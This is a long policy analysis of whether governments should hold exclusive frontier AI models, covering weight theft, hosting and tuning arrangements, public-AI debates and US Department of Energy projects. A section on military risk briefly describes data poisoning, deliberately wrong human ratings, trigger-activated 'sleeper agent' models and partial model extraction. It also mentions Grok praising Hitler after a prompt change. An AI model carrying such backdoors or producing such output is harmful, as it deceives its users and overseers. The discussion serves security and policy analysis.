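# Government-Built and Government-Exclusive Frontier AI Models as an Alternative to Shared Commercial Models

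## What is a government-exclusive model, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A government-exclusive AI model is one whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) only a government may use. Governments today mostly rely on the same frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) as companies and private citizens. Proposals for an exclusive model stem from the worry that anyone who steals a company's model also has a copy of the model the government relies on.

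The term "government-exclusive model" covers a wide range of systems, from a commercial model retrained on secret documents to one that a government laboratory trains from scratch. They do not all give the same protection, because that depends on how developers make a model and what a thief would obtain.

### Weights, training and copying

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections running from one layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. A training program sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring how wrong the output is, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error.

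Most of the data is used in base training, also called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers feeding the network billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for a particular task. Further training then adapts it to a purpose. For example, a developer might train it on a large set of radiology images or reward it for answers that people prefer. This stage takes a lot of human labour but less computing than base training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can then run the model, which is called inference and doesn't change the weights.

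Expensive training produces a set of files containing the model's weights. Researchers at RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect these files and explained why a thief would want them more than anything else the developer has. Rebuilding a model takes the data, chips and know-how that went into it, whereas a thief with the weights needs only the architecture, which is the layout of the network before training, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and that a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

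Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At those prices, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These figures date from 2024, and the newer *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief who copies a model avoids the development cost, while the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

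### The shared-weights problem

Suppose a tax office, an intelligence agency and an army headquarters all run the same weights that a company sells to the public as a service. An adversary that steals those weights once has a working copy of the model all three use. It can study the copy in private for as long as it likes to find where the model fails, and each failure it finds applies to every office running those weights.

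Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model in private, unlike an ordinary customer. A company that keeps its weights to itself can monitor how people use the model and correct faults as they appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that these controls make flaws harder to find, but that attackers may be able to find them by examining a similar model whose weights are public. If so, a stolen copy of the model itself should help them more.

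Theft also does a second kind of damage, which a separate government model does not prevent. The thief can strip out the company's safeguards and use the stolen model for software, intelligence analysis or anything else the model is good at. A government-exclusive model addresses the narrower harm, an adversary's ability to study the state's own tools. A government that worries mainly about the wider harm has more reason to spend its money on protecting the companies from theft.

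Public evidence does not settle how likely such a theft is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. The two findings are consistent if leaks are counted separately from thefts. Neither is very reassuring, because a foreign intelligence service that had stolen a model would be unlikely to announce it.

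Two unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek report on the story. A company at that level can fend off ordinary attacks but remains open to espionage by technically advanced states. This evidence is anonymous and second-hand, though Anthropic conceded in the same report that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats.

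Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. The specialists put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets at the top of their list by importance. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security, as the paper discloses.)

### Five arrangements, from shared to separate

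A government can use a frontier model in several ways, which differ in how separate the model is from the one the public uses. It can buy the *public commercial service* like any other customer. It can run a *hosted copy*, which is a commercial model's weights on machines the government controls. It can make an *adapted copy* by training a commercial or open base model further on its own data. It can pay a company for a *reserved model*, which the company trains from the start for government use and offers to nobody else. Or a government body can run the base training itself, which produces a *government-trained model*.

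| Arrangement | Who trained the base | Who holds the weights that the government uses | Who else has them | What a thief of the public model owns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public commercial service | A company | The company | Every customer uses them | The government's model |
| Hosted copy | A company | The government and the company | Every customer uses the same weights elsewhere | An exact twin |
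| Adapted copy | A company or an open developer | The government, perhaps with a contractor | Nobody, but others have the parent | The parent |
| Reserved model | A company | The company, the government or both | Nobody | A sibling from the same maker |
| Government-trained model | A government body | The government | Nobody | A different model, perhaps with overlapping training data |

The hosted copy is the easiest to mistake for a separate model, because it solves a real problem by keeping documents and questions on government machines. Craig Martell of the US Defense Department's digital and AI office likened any input into a public AI tool to a public release of the information, a remark that *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) quotes with approval. A hosted copy addresses that concern, but it gives no protection if the public model is stolen, because the thief's file and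 the government's file are the same.

Adapted copies of commercial models are harder to classify. Khlaaf and colleagues described AI companies working with militaries to train commercial models further on military data, and Khlaaf told Defense One (2024) that some firms were pitching models already trained on commercial data, not models trained purely on military data. The adapted weights can be fully government-exclusive even though the commercial model they came from is not. Someone who steals that commercial model has what the adapted copy started from, but not the government's data or the changes made by further training. How much the theft helps them attack the adapted copy depends on attack transfer, the chance that an attack prepared on one model also works on another.

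An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, is the worst available parent for a government that wants to keep adversaries from studying its model, because they can get the parent without stealing it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a polemical single-author preprint, recommends open weights for a different aim, state control, because no vendor can withdraw a model that the government already holds. That seems right as far as withdrawal goes, so the two aims conflict in the choice of parent.

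A reserved model is not derived from a public one, so someone who steals the company's public model does not get the government's weights. The two models may still have much in common, because the company is likely to reuse its architecture, its methods and much of its data. If the company stores both sets of weights together, a single break-in could take both.

A government that trains its own model can remove the company from the process. The result will probably still overlap with commercial models, because developers rely so heavily on public text from the internet. Distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, could also add to the overlap. It is cheap and works well. But if a government laboratory used a commercial model as the teacher, it would own weights that nobody else has, and those weights would imitate the model it wanted to avoid.

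Khlaaf and colleagues favour separation for a different reason. They argue that nobody can trace all the data and human labour behind a commercial model, so a military user cannot be sure that no one tampered with it along the way. This argument does not depend on theft, and a reserved or government-trained model would solve the problem only if its makers kept better records. They also concede that military-exclusive models would still be inaccurate in the ways all such models are, and that outsiders could still learn about them in some ways.

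### Why a classified network is not a separate model

Much of the American activity happens at the national laboratories, US Department of Energy research centres that house some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, serve the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Secret work runs on classified networks, which only people with security clearance may use. The best-known American ones are SIPRNET and JWICS, which Grogan describes as physically and logically separate from the commercial internet. A system is air-gapped when it has no network connection to the public internet.

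NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, was running OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models. Venado had moved to a classified network earlier that year, and researchers at all three laboratories share it for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

The model at Los Alamos is a hosted copy of an OpenAI o-series model, not a separate government model. The classified network limits who can reach the machine, and that protection is worth having. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and it recommended completely isolated networks for some of the most sensitive work with weights. But OpenAI also sold o-series models to the public, and a commercial developer has to keep its weights where it can serve paying customers over the internet. Security at Los Alamos doesn't protect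 that copy, so an adversary who wants to study the model can target the company instead. However well the government guards its own copy, the chance that the model is stolen is at least as high as the chance that it is stolen from the company.

A model can also be exclusive to a government without being isolated. A government could train its own model and run it on ordinary machines connected to the internet. No company would have the same model, but the government's only copy would be much easier to reach.

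Some governments want their own copy because another state could cut off their access, a concern that has little to do with theft. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, take this as proof that a supplier state can revoke access. They think smaller states can realistically gain control over running a model, but that only a handful of states can train frontier models at the pace of the leaders.

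The two fears call for different arrangements. A state that fears being cut off may be well enough served by a hosted copy or an open-weight model on its own machines. But if it fears the theft of a shared model, it needs weights with a separate origin, so someone must pay for another round of base training.

### Four tests

More separation has drawbacks, and four tests help determine whether a given arrangement is worth them. The first is isolation, the purpose of separating the models, which means how little someone who steals the public model learns about the government's. The table gives a rough ranking but doesn't show how much each step is worth.

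A separate model's biggest risk is falling behind in capability. The usual measure is capability lag, the number of months by which a model trails the best one available at the same date. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, as quoted in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026), commits the US government to giving national security staff the most capable models "without delay". A government model a year behind would be hard to reconcile with that commitment, however well isolated it was.

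Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so a government that has paid for one competitive model will have to pay again for the next.

The last test is how likely spies are to steal the government's own weights. The weights are still files, and a foreign intelligence service that wanted to study the state's tools would now know which ones to target. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that governments have classified intelligence about attackers that AI developers lack. But governments would not necessarily use it to protect a model better than a company can.

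## Who wants governments to have their own models, and who objects?

Most people who argue for government models have reasons other than the risk that a shared model could be stolen. Some think commercial models are too poorly documented and tested for military work. Others want the state to have its own AI expertise, fear that a company could refuse to serve it, or want the United States to beat China to more powerful systems. A government can meet some of these concerns with a hosted copy of a company's model, at much lower cost than training its own from scratch.

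### Commercial models as a military risk

The safety argument comes mainly from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. Builders of military and safety-critical systems normally have to document everything that goes into a system at every stage. Commercial models don't meet this traceability requirement, so Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that armed forces may need models built separately from commercial ones.

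An adversary could exploit the missing records in several ways. Someone who controls web pages that developers collect can plant harmful examples there (data poisoning). A person paid to score a model's answers can score them wrongly on purpose to make the model worse at a chosen subject. Khlaaf and colleagues also warn of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular input triggers different behavior. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably miss this behavior.

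They also doubt that keeping weights secret protects much. They call the debate over publishing weights futile because an adversary can recover training data and parts of a model by sending it questions and studying the answers. That goes too far. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, one of the papers they cite, describes recovering only part of a model, which is worth much less than the whole. But they have a point about shared models, because an adversary can probe a public model through an ordinary subscription without stealing anything. A government model on a closed network would remove that option. Khlaaf and colleagues count this kind of extraction as a weakness of military-exclusive models too, but it requires seeing the model's outputs, which few outsiders could do on a classified network.

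Khlaaf and colleagues are more worried that any army could use commercial models, which learn from ordinary people's personal data, to find and target those people. A separate military model would not prevent this, because the public models would still contain the data. The researchers want developers to remove personal data from training sets, whether or not armies have their own models.

On military models, they ask policymakers only to assess whether anyone can build a military-exclusive model without commercial sources, and whether it would be more accurate and keep intelligence safer. Khlaaf has since spoken more firmly, saying in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that commercial models pose "a much more significant safety and security threat" than models built for military purposes.

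Khlaaf was responding to contracts worth up to $200 million each the US Defense Department had awarded to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. DefenseScoop asked the department whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before the awards. An official replied that the department was "exercising risk management practices" and declined to say more. Khlaaf said that proper testing usually takes much longer than the awards had allowed, and that the department had recently halved its office for operational testing. She thought, based on public evaluation results, that the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems.

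Khlaaf also pointed to xAI's Grok, which praised Adolf Hitler after the company changed its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). She thought this showed how much control a vendor has over a model that soldiers might rely on.

In its defence, the department says that these were prototypes and that it would assess the risks as it went along. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was happy for staff to experiment, but said that operational use requires confidence, which comes from both the companies' test results and the government's own tests.

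But a department that skips tests on a commercial model can skip them on its own model too, and fewer outsiders would notice. A government-hosted copy of a commercial model would address much of the complaint, because the government could test a fixed set of weights for as long as it liked and no vendor could rewrite the system prompt overnight.

Traceability, by contrast, does require training a new base model on documented data. A government laboratory that trained on the usual web text would take in the same planted pages as everyone else. Leaving out web text would avoid that but would probably produce a much narrower model. Khlaaf might accept that limitation, since she and her co-authors say that narrow models built for one military purpose do better at their task than general ones. If so, their argument is a stronger case for small specialised systems than for a government-owned frontier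 model.

They also write that it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models (general-purpose models of the commercial kind). Taken literally, this weakens the case for separation, because a military model of the same design would be open to the attacks that work on public ones.

### Public expertise and a public option

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a US university policy group, makes the fullest case for a government training its own models. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) proposes that the US government own and run data centres, cloud services and models alongside private ones, and that it regulate AI companies much as it regulates public utilities.

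Supporters of government-built models point first to the government's dependence on a handful of companies whose interests may differ from its own. Once an agency has no alternative, a supplier can raise its prices or withhold its product. Companies also spend too little on things that bring no profit, such as safety research. A government with its own models and experts could do that research and would know when a contractor was offering it a bad deal.

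Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot program that gives researchers computing power, isn't truly public because companies contribute the computers. By that demanding standard, a hosted copy of an OpenAI model wouldn't be public either.

They have a further reason that applies only if AI turns out to be catastrophically dangerous. They would then want public officials to encounter the most powerful systems first, in a classified facility, because a company has a commercial motive to release its product early. They cite the government's long experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. They admit that the same government has spied on civil rights leaders, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight, which would be harder to provide inside a classified facility.

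In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, gives an exasperated, almost line-by-line response to Sitaraman and Pascal's paper. His main objection is about staffing. They expect to find "more affordable mission-driven staff", but he says no such people exist in AI. He thinks money alone wouldn't attract the best people either, because they also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports high performers.

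Lockwood adds that most of the money would go on duplicating data centres and models that companies have already built. He also thinks the paper overlooks what the government does well. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have provided national supercomputers for decades through contractors such as UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Lockwood says he is an expert in neither AI nor policy, but he has worked in government supercomputing, and his objections are strongest there.

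Sitaraman and Pascal anticipated objections that their plan was too expensive, too slow and redundant. They answer that public AI would complement private AI, and that the US government has done such things before, citing the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed. They see the need to hire many technical people as an advantage, because they think the government has neglected its own abilities for too long. These precedents support their case less than they suppose. In Warp Speed the government paid companies to develop and make Covid vaccines, and contractors built most of the Apollo hardware, so both are good examples of the partnerships that Lockwood defends.

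Pay figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* support Lockwood's point about hiring. People who join AI companies straight from a doctorate often earn twice the pay cap that applies to nearly all government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. To get around this, the Federation proposes a federally funded research and development center, which an outside organisation runs for a government agency and which can recruit more freely than the agency itself. The Federation also expects freedom to publish to attract researchers who are tired of company secrecy.

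This laboratory would belong to the Department of Commerce and would measure and evaluate other people's models. It could build small models from scratch for its experiments, but it would not train frontier models, largely because of the cost. The federation estimates that creating an industry-scale model costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while experiments on existing models need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. A small prototype of the laboratory, with dozens of researchers and support staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The federation compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

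If the federation is right, a government can have experts who understand how models work and can tell a good contract from a bad one, for much less than it would cost to stay at the frontier. That would remove much of the case for a government-trained model, but not the claim that some safety research requires control over full-scale training. This claim is plausible, since the ideal way to learn how poisoned data affects a very large model is to train one with the poisoned data and one without it. But Sitaraman and Pascal don't name an experiment that requires such control, and the federation thinks existing models are enough for evaluation.

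Sitaraman and Karun Parek have since surveyed public AI in nine countries. Their survey, described in Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*, sorts government programmes into outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. Only the public option matches what Sitaraman and Pascal had asked for.

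### A model that no vendor can withdraw

Sitaraman and Pascal warned that a contractor might withhold its product over a political disagreement. Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever done this, and said he couldn't picture a successful company taking the risk. Sitaraman and Pascal's best example was Elon Musk, who had acknowledged withholding his Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. Lockwood replied that Musk is not an agent of the US government, and asked whether they wanted a federal Starlink as well.

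That worry, raised in 2024, looks less far-fetched now. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and excluded it from government contracts after a dispute over the limits the company set on military use. The shutdown of Anthropic's top models in June was different because the US government caused it, so having a friendlier supplier would not have helped the allied governments that lost access.

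Grogan recommends open-weight models because they give governments more control. He says a vendor can change its usage policy, run out of money or lack staff with security clearances. He thinks open-weight models now match the best commercial ones. If so, a government could get what it needs without paying to train a base model. He also expects a permanent split between commercial AI and classified AI, with different data and rules for each.

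But Grogan also says that in early 2026 the leading open reasoning models came mostly from Chinese institutions. An American agency that adopted one would be safe from a vendor's refusal but would have to trust untraceable data and labour from a rival country. The control argument and Khlaaf's argument can therefore conflict. An agency that took both seriously would want an open model from its own country or an ally, and might have to accept a weaker one.

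The US armed forces already control software that they did not write from scratch. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* notes that Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites run on operating systems derived from Linux, which anyone may copy and change. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer can read source code and find a malicious line.

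A commentary in Fortune (2026) presents government-led model development as one way for the United States to avoid outsourcing its security, alongside research partnerships and open-weight models designed for defence. It appeals to tradition: "We build our own ships. We design our own weapons." But private shipyards build the Navy's warships to the Navy's specifications. The closest equivalent in AI is a reserved model, which a company builds to order, so the tradition is not a reason for officials to train models themselves.

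A hosted copy prevents a sudden cut-off only if the government has the model's weights and the right to keep using them. Vendors may not agree to that. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that it would be "a big deal" if the companies had given the Pentagon their raw weights, because the government could then do much more with the models. An Anthropic official told the same reporter that the company does not share its weights.

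Even a government that gets a model's weights has only the version that was delivered, and the vendor can refuse to supply the next one if the two have a dispute. To be fully independent of vendors, a government would have to keep training new models of its own. Buying from several companies is a much cheaper way to guard against losing one supplier. The Pentagon had awarded contracts to three other companies before the government excluded Anthropic. However, having several suppliers wouldn't help an ally if Washington restricted all of them.

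Some people object to state control in principle. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* rejects both state control of innovation and corporate control of defence. It recommends a partnership in which companies lead on technology and governments make the decisions about national security. That division seems reasonable, but it still needs a rule for what happens when a company refuses a government's request. One possible rule is that the government could keep a copy of the model's weights.

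### Racing China, and the Manhattan Project comparison

The most ambitious proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and acquire it. It defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human abilities in every kind of thinking. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology.

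The commission's premises were that China is catching up and that the first country to reach AGI will gain a great advantage. Its conclusion also requires that a government programme get there sooner than the companies would alone. This third premise is the hardest to defend, because the companies already have the chips, the researchers and the best models.

The original Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, had no commercial leader to catch up with, because no company was selling atomic bombs. To repeat the project in AI, the government would have to draw people and computers away from AI companies or hire the companies themselves. The commission seems to have had hiring in mind, since Snider (2024), in *The New Cold War*, describes its recommendation as a public-private partnership. The wartime project also relied on corporate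 contractors to build and run its plants.

A partnership of this kind might not produce a government-exclusive model. That would depend on who owned the weights at the end and whether the company could sell access to them. If the aim is only to be first, Congress could subsidise the companies and leave the weights with them, so the race argument does not require a government-trained model or a hosted copy. State ownership does not guarantee exclusivity either. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project passed its bomb design to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

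Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue against the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a rival would see an all-out American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to its survival, and would sabotage the project before losing the race, for instance with cyberattacks on the data centres. The objection carries extra weight coming from Schmidt, the former head of Google, because he takes the Chinese challenge seriously. He had co-chaired a national commission on AI which, as Sitaraman and Pascal recount, warned in 2021 that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it did not act.

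The threat of sabotage depends more on what a project is for than on who runs it. A rival would have the same motive to sabotage a company close to superintelligence as a government project at the same stage. It would have very little motive to sabotage a government model that trailed the commercial ones and did office work on a classified network, if it could tell the two kinds of project apart, which secrecy would make difficult.

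The race argument still has support at the top of the US government. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said, quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). But the administration has so far looked to companies to win the race. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the force will not be an AI research laboratory.

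Its mandate is mostly oversight. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force will review the risks of AI and how the government learns of breaches and hacks, and will suggest stronger responses under existing law. The reported mandate does not include building a government model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, also favours a partnership in which the industry regulates itself and works with the government on safety and security.

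The force must also recommend what role the federal government should play in AI, so it could give a more ambitious answer. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that work had begun, so the recommendations should arrive around February 2027.

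## What has the US Department of Energy built?

President Trump created the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI, and made the Department of Energy responsible for it. The government compares the programme to the Manhattan Project. There is no public sign that the department has a frontier model of its own, let alone one that only the government may use. Its laboratories have trained small language models for research, and the three nuclear weapons laboratories have built a prototype that they describe only in outline. The larger models are still only planned, and most of the plans start with a model that a company trains.

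| Project | State | Who runs the base training | Arrangement | Can an outsider get the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT | Small models trained | Argonne National Laboratory | Government-trained, not exclusive | Argonne planned to share its models with researchers |
| Tuned reasoning models (Genesis Mission) | Promised in April 2026 | US companies | Adapted copy | Not the tuned weights, but the parent is a commercial product |
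| Models for single scientific fields (Genesis Mission) | In development | Varies | Government-trained or adapted | Varies |
| Genesis-Science-1 | In development | Arcee AI, a company | Public open-weight model | Yes, by download after release |
| Chandler, the weapons laboratories' prototype | Working prototype | Not public | Adapted copy or government-trained | Nothing suggests so |

### AuroraGPT and the plans of 2024

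The department's first large language model, intended for science, was supposed to have one trillion parameters. (Parameters are also called weights, and their number is the usual measure of a model's size.) The chipmaker Intel announced that target in 2023, according to Wccftech's *Intel Announces Aurora genAI, Generative AI Model With 1 Trillion Parameters* (2023). The plan was to train the model on Aurora, a supercomputer with Intel chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* reported that early tests used 64 of Aurora's roughly 10,000 nodes, the separate computers that make it up.

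The models that Argonne went on to train are far smaller. Slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025) describe training AuroraGPT-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on two trillion tokens of text. Newer project slides, also titled *AuroraGPT*, add a two-billion-parameter model trained on seven trillion tokens, and either model would fit on one good graphics card.

Argonne had learned to use much more of Aurora at once, training the newer model on up to 520 nodes, compared with 64 for the older one, but it had not put more computing into the newer model. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. One model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the other had 2 billion parameters and trained on 7 trillion tokens, so each took about 8.4 × 10²² operations.

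Argonne paid for AuroraGPT from its internal research budget, and the team wanted to learn how to build such models as much as to have one. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), a talk by one of the project's leaders, lists the questions the team hoped to answer, including whether adding scientific papers and experimental data to ordinary web text makes a model better at science. Because language models learn from text, the team had other language models turn database records into prose.

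The next model was to have 70 billion parameters. *AuroraGPT*, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's summary of the project, mentions models with 400 billion parameters or more. There is no public sign that Argonne has trained anything on that scale.

The summary also links the project to FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology), which the department proposed in 2024. The plan included general-purpose scientific models, and Argonne described AuroraGPT as a pilot for the methods needed to build them. No model has appeared under the FASST name.

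Other planning from 2024 carried over into the Genesis Mission. According to training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), the department developed the mission's research topics from 134 submissions its offices made in late 2024, which it merged and cut to 21. One topic is cybersecurity for AI-driven science, including protecting model weights.

AuroraGPT is government-trained, because Argonne did the base training itself. It was never meant to be exclusive, since the team planned to share its models with other scientists. It also has a lot in common with commercial models, because much of its general text came from Dolma, a public collection that includes web pages, Wikipedia, books and computer code.

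By September 2025, Argonne's own AI service offered its scientists about 30 models, only four of which were versions of AuroraGPT. Most of the others were open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Google, along with several from the Chinese company Alibaba. Argonne hosts copies of these models, and their weights are publicly available, so no one needs to steal them.

In February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine national laboratories spent a day trying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on more than 2,800 research problems. Thakur lists helping the companies improve their models as one of the goals. That is a sensible way to get better tools for science, but it puts the laboratories' expertise into the shared models.

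Hardware probably did not hold AuroraGPT back, because the same government machine can handle base training of much larger models. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes base training there with models of up to 220 billion parameters. When the researchers used 32 times as many processors, they kept about 90 per cent of the ideal gain in speed. They thank Argonne in their acknowledgements for access to Aurora, so the department did not build these models for itself.

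### What the Genesis Mission promises

President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the Secretary of Energy to set up a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. The platform is to include "domain-specific foundation models", which are large models for particular fields such as materials science or biology. The order does not call for a general-purpose model to rival the commercial ones or reserve any model for government use.

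Most of its security provisions apply existing rules. The platform must meet the usual requirements on classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity, and the department must vet outside users and collaborators. There are no separate rules for protecting model weights. The provisions on contracts may matter more to a government that wants an exclusive model. The department must write standard agreements for sharing models with partners, and policies on who owns what they make together. If a laboratory and a company build a model jointly, those terms will determine whether the company can sell it to anyone else.

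The order also required the department to choose an initial set of data and models within 120 days and to track where they came from. This provides some of the traceability that Khlaaf wants for military systems. But good records of the government's own data would not show what a company had put into its base model.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, lists what the department plans to deliver. The first item is "tuned frontier reasoning models" for the department and NNSA. A reasoning model works through a problem in steps before it answers, and tuning means further training. The department also plans to build agents on US companies' best reasoning models. Agents are programs that let a model use tools and carry out a series of tasks.

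The tuned models would be adapted copies. The agents would be no more separate than the models they run on, because an agent adds instructions and tools, not new weights. An adversary who stole a company's model would have the part of the agent that does the reasoning, but not the government's tools or data.

The fact sheet does not specify which models the department will tune or who will hold the tuned versions. Some AI companies tune a customer's version on their own servers and keep the weights there. The government would then have exclusive use of a model it did not hold, and a thief inside the company could take both the tuned version and the original model. Argonne's slides show the mission using language models both in the cloud and on the laboratories' own machines, so the arrangement may differ by project.

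The department also promises specialised models built from its simulations and experiments, some adapted from existing models and others trained for the purpose. These could be well isolated from commercial models. For example, a model that predicts how an alloy behaves may not need web text, so stealing a commercial chatbot would reveal very little about it. But the alloy model could not replace the chatbot, because it could not summarise a report or write a program.

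The Department of Energy makes its most ambitious promises in a companion fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*. It plans to develop a way to train models with hundreds of billions to a trillion parameters, and systems that work in open, restricted and classified settings. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that NNSA will concentrate on the classified side, including "advanced model capabilities". These plans would enable the department to train a large exclusive model, but they do not commit it to doing so.

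In its infrastructure plan, the department says it will serve "trillions of tokens per minute" to its scientists, a figure that is hard to believe. Argonne's service produced about 3,500 tokens per second on each node of its Sophia computer in 2025, according to Thakur. At that rate, one trillion tokens per minute would take nearly five million nodes. Newer chips are much faster, but the figure still looks like a slogan or a mistake, and is a reason to read the rest of the fact sheet with some caution.

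By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had made more progress on organisation than on models. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that it had unveiled its platform and funded research teams. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year.

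The mission's models project made its first release in October 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes a free package of guidance that helps AI coding tools with scientific work. It covers safety checks, data management and running several agents together. Researchers may well find it useful, but the package is not a model and depends on whichever one they already have.

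Companies are involved at almost every stage. Large teams applying for Genesis funding had to include a private-sector partner. FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* reported that 11 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, later pledged AI tools and computing credits. The department wants original work, and Argonne warns applicants in its slides that "Apply ChatGPT to our data" will not win funding. But a team can meet that requirement with a new research method and still use a commercial model to carry it out.

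### Genesis-Science-1

A company, Arcee AI, will provide the mission's first large language model, Genesis-Science-1 (GS1). The department and Arcee, a San Francisco firm founded in 2023, announced the model in July 2026. They want it to handle the messy parts of scientific computing, such as repairing old Fortran code, restarting a half-finished simulation or deciding which of several conflicting logs to trust.

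Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) puts GS1 in the "trillion-parameter class" and says it will build on the next generation of the company's Trinity models. The largest current Trinity model has 400 billion parameters, according to Dina's *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (2026). It uses only 13 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts that makes a large model cheaper to run. GS1 would therefore be a considerable step up for both Arcee and the department.

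Arcee AI is doing most of the building. According to its press release (Arcee AI, 2026), the company will find the computers, prepare the training data, do all the training and release the model. The national laboratories will supply scientific material, set realistic tasks and judge the results. Some of the training will take place in "workbenches", which are copies of real research projects, including their code, data, failed runs and error messages. The finished system will record its work, and people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of computers.

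Outsiders can also contribute material through two tracks, which the Department of Energy (2026) describes on a website run by Argonne. The first takes text, code and documents for base training and the stages just after it. The second takes worked examples, practice tasks and tests for later training. Applicants first send only a description of their material, then hand it over if the department selects them.

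| Track | Apply by | Deliver by |
|---|---|---|
| Material for base training | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 |
| Examples, tasks and tests for later training | 25 August 2026 | 14 September 2026 |

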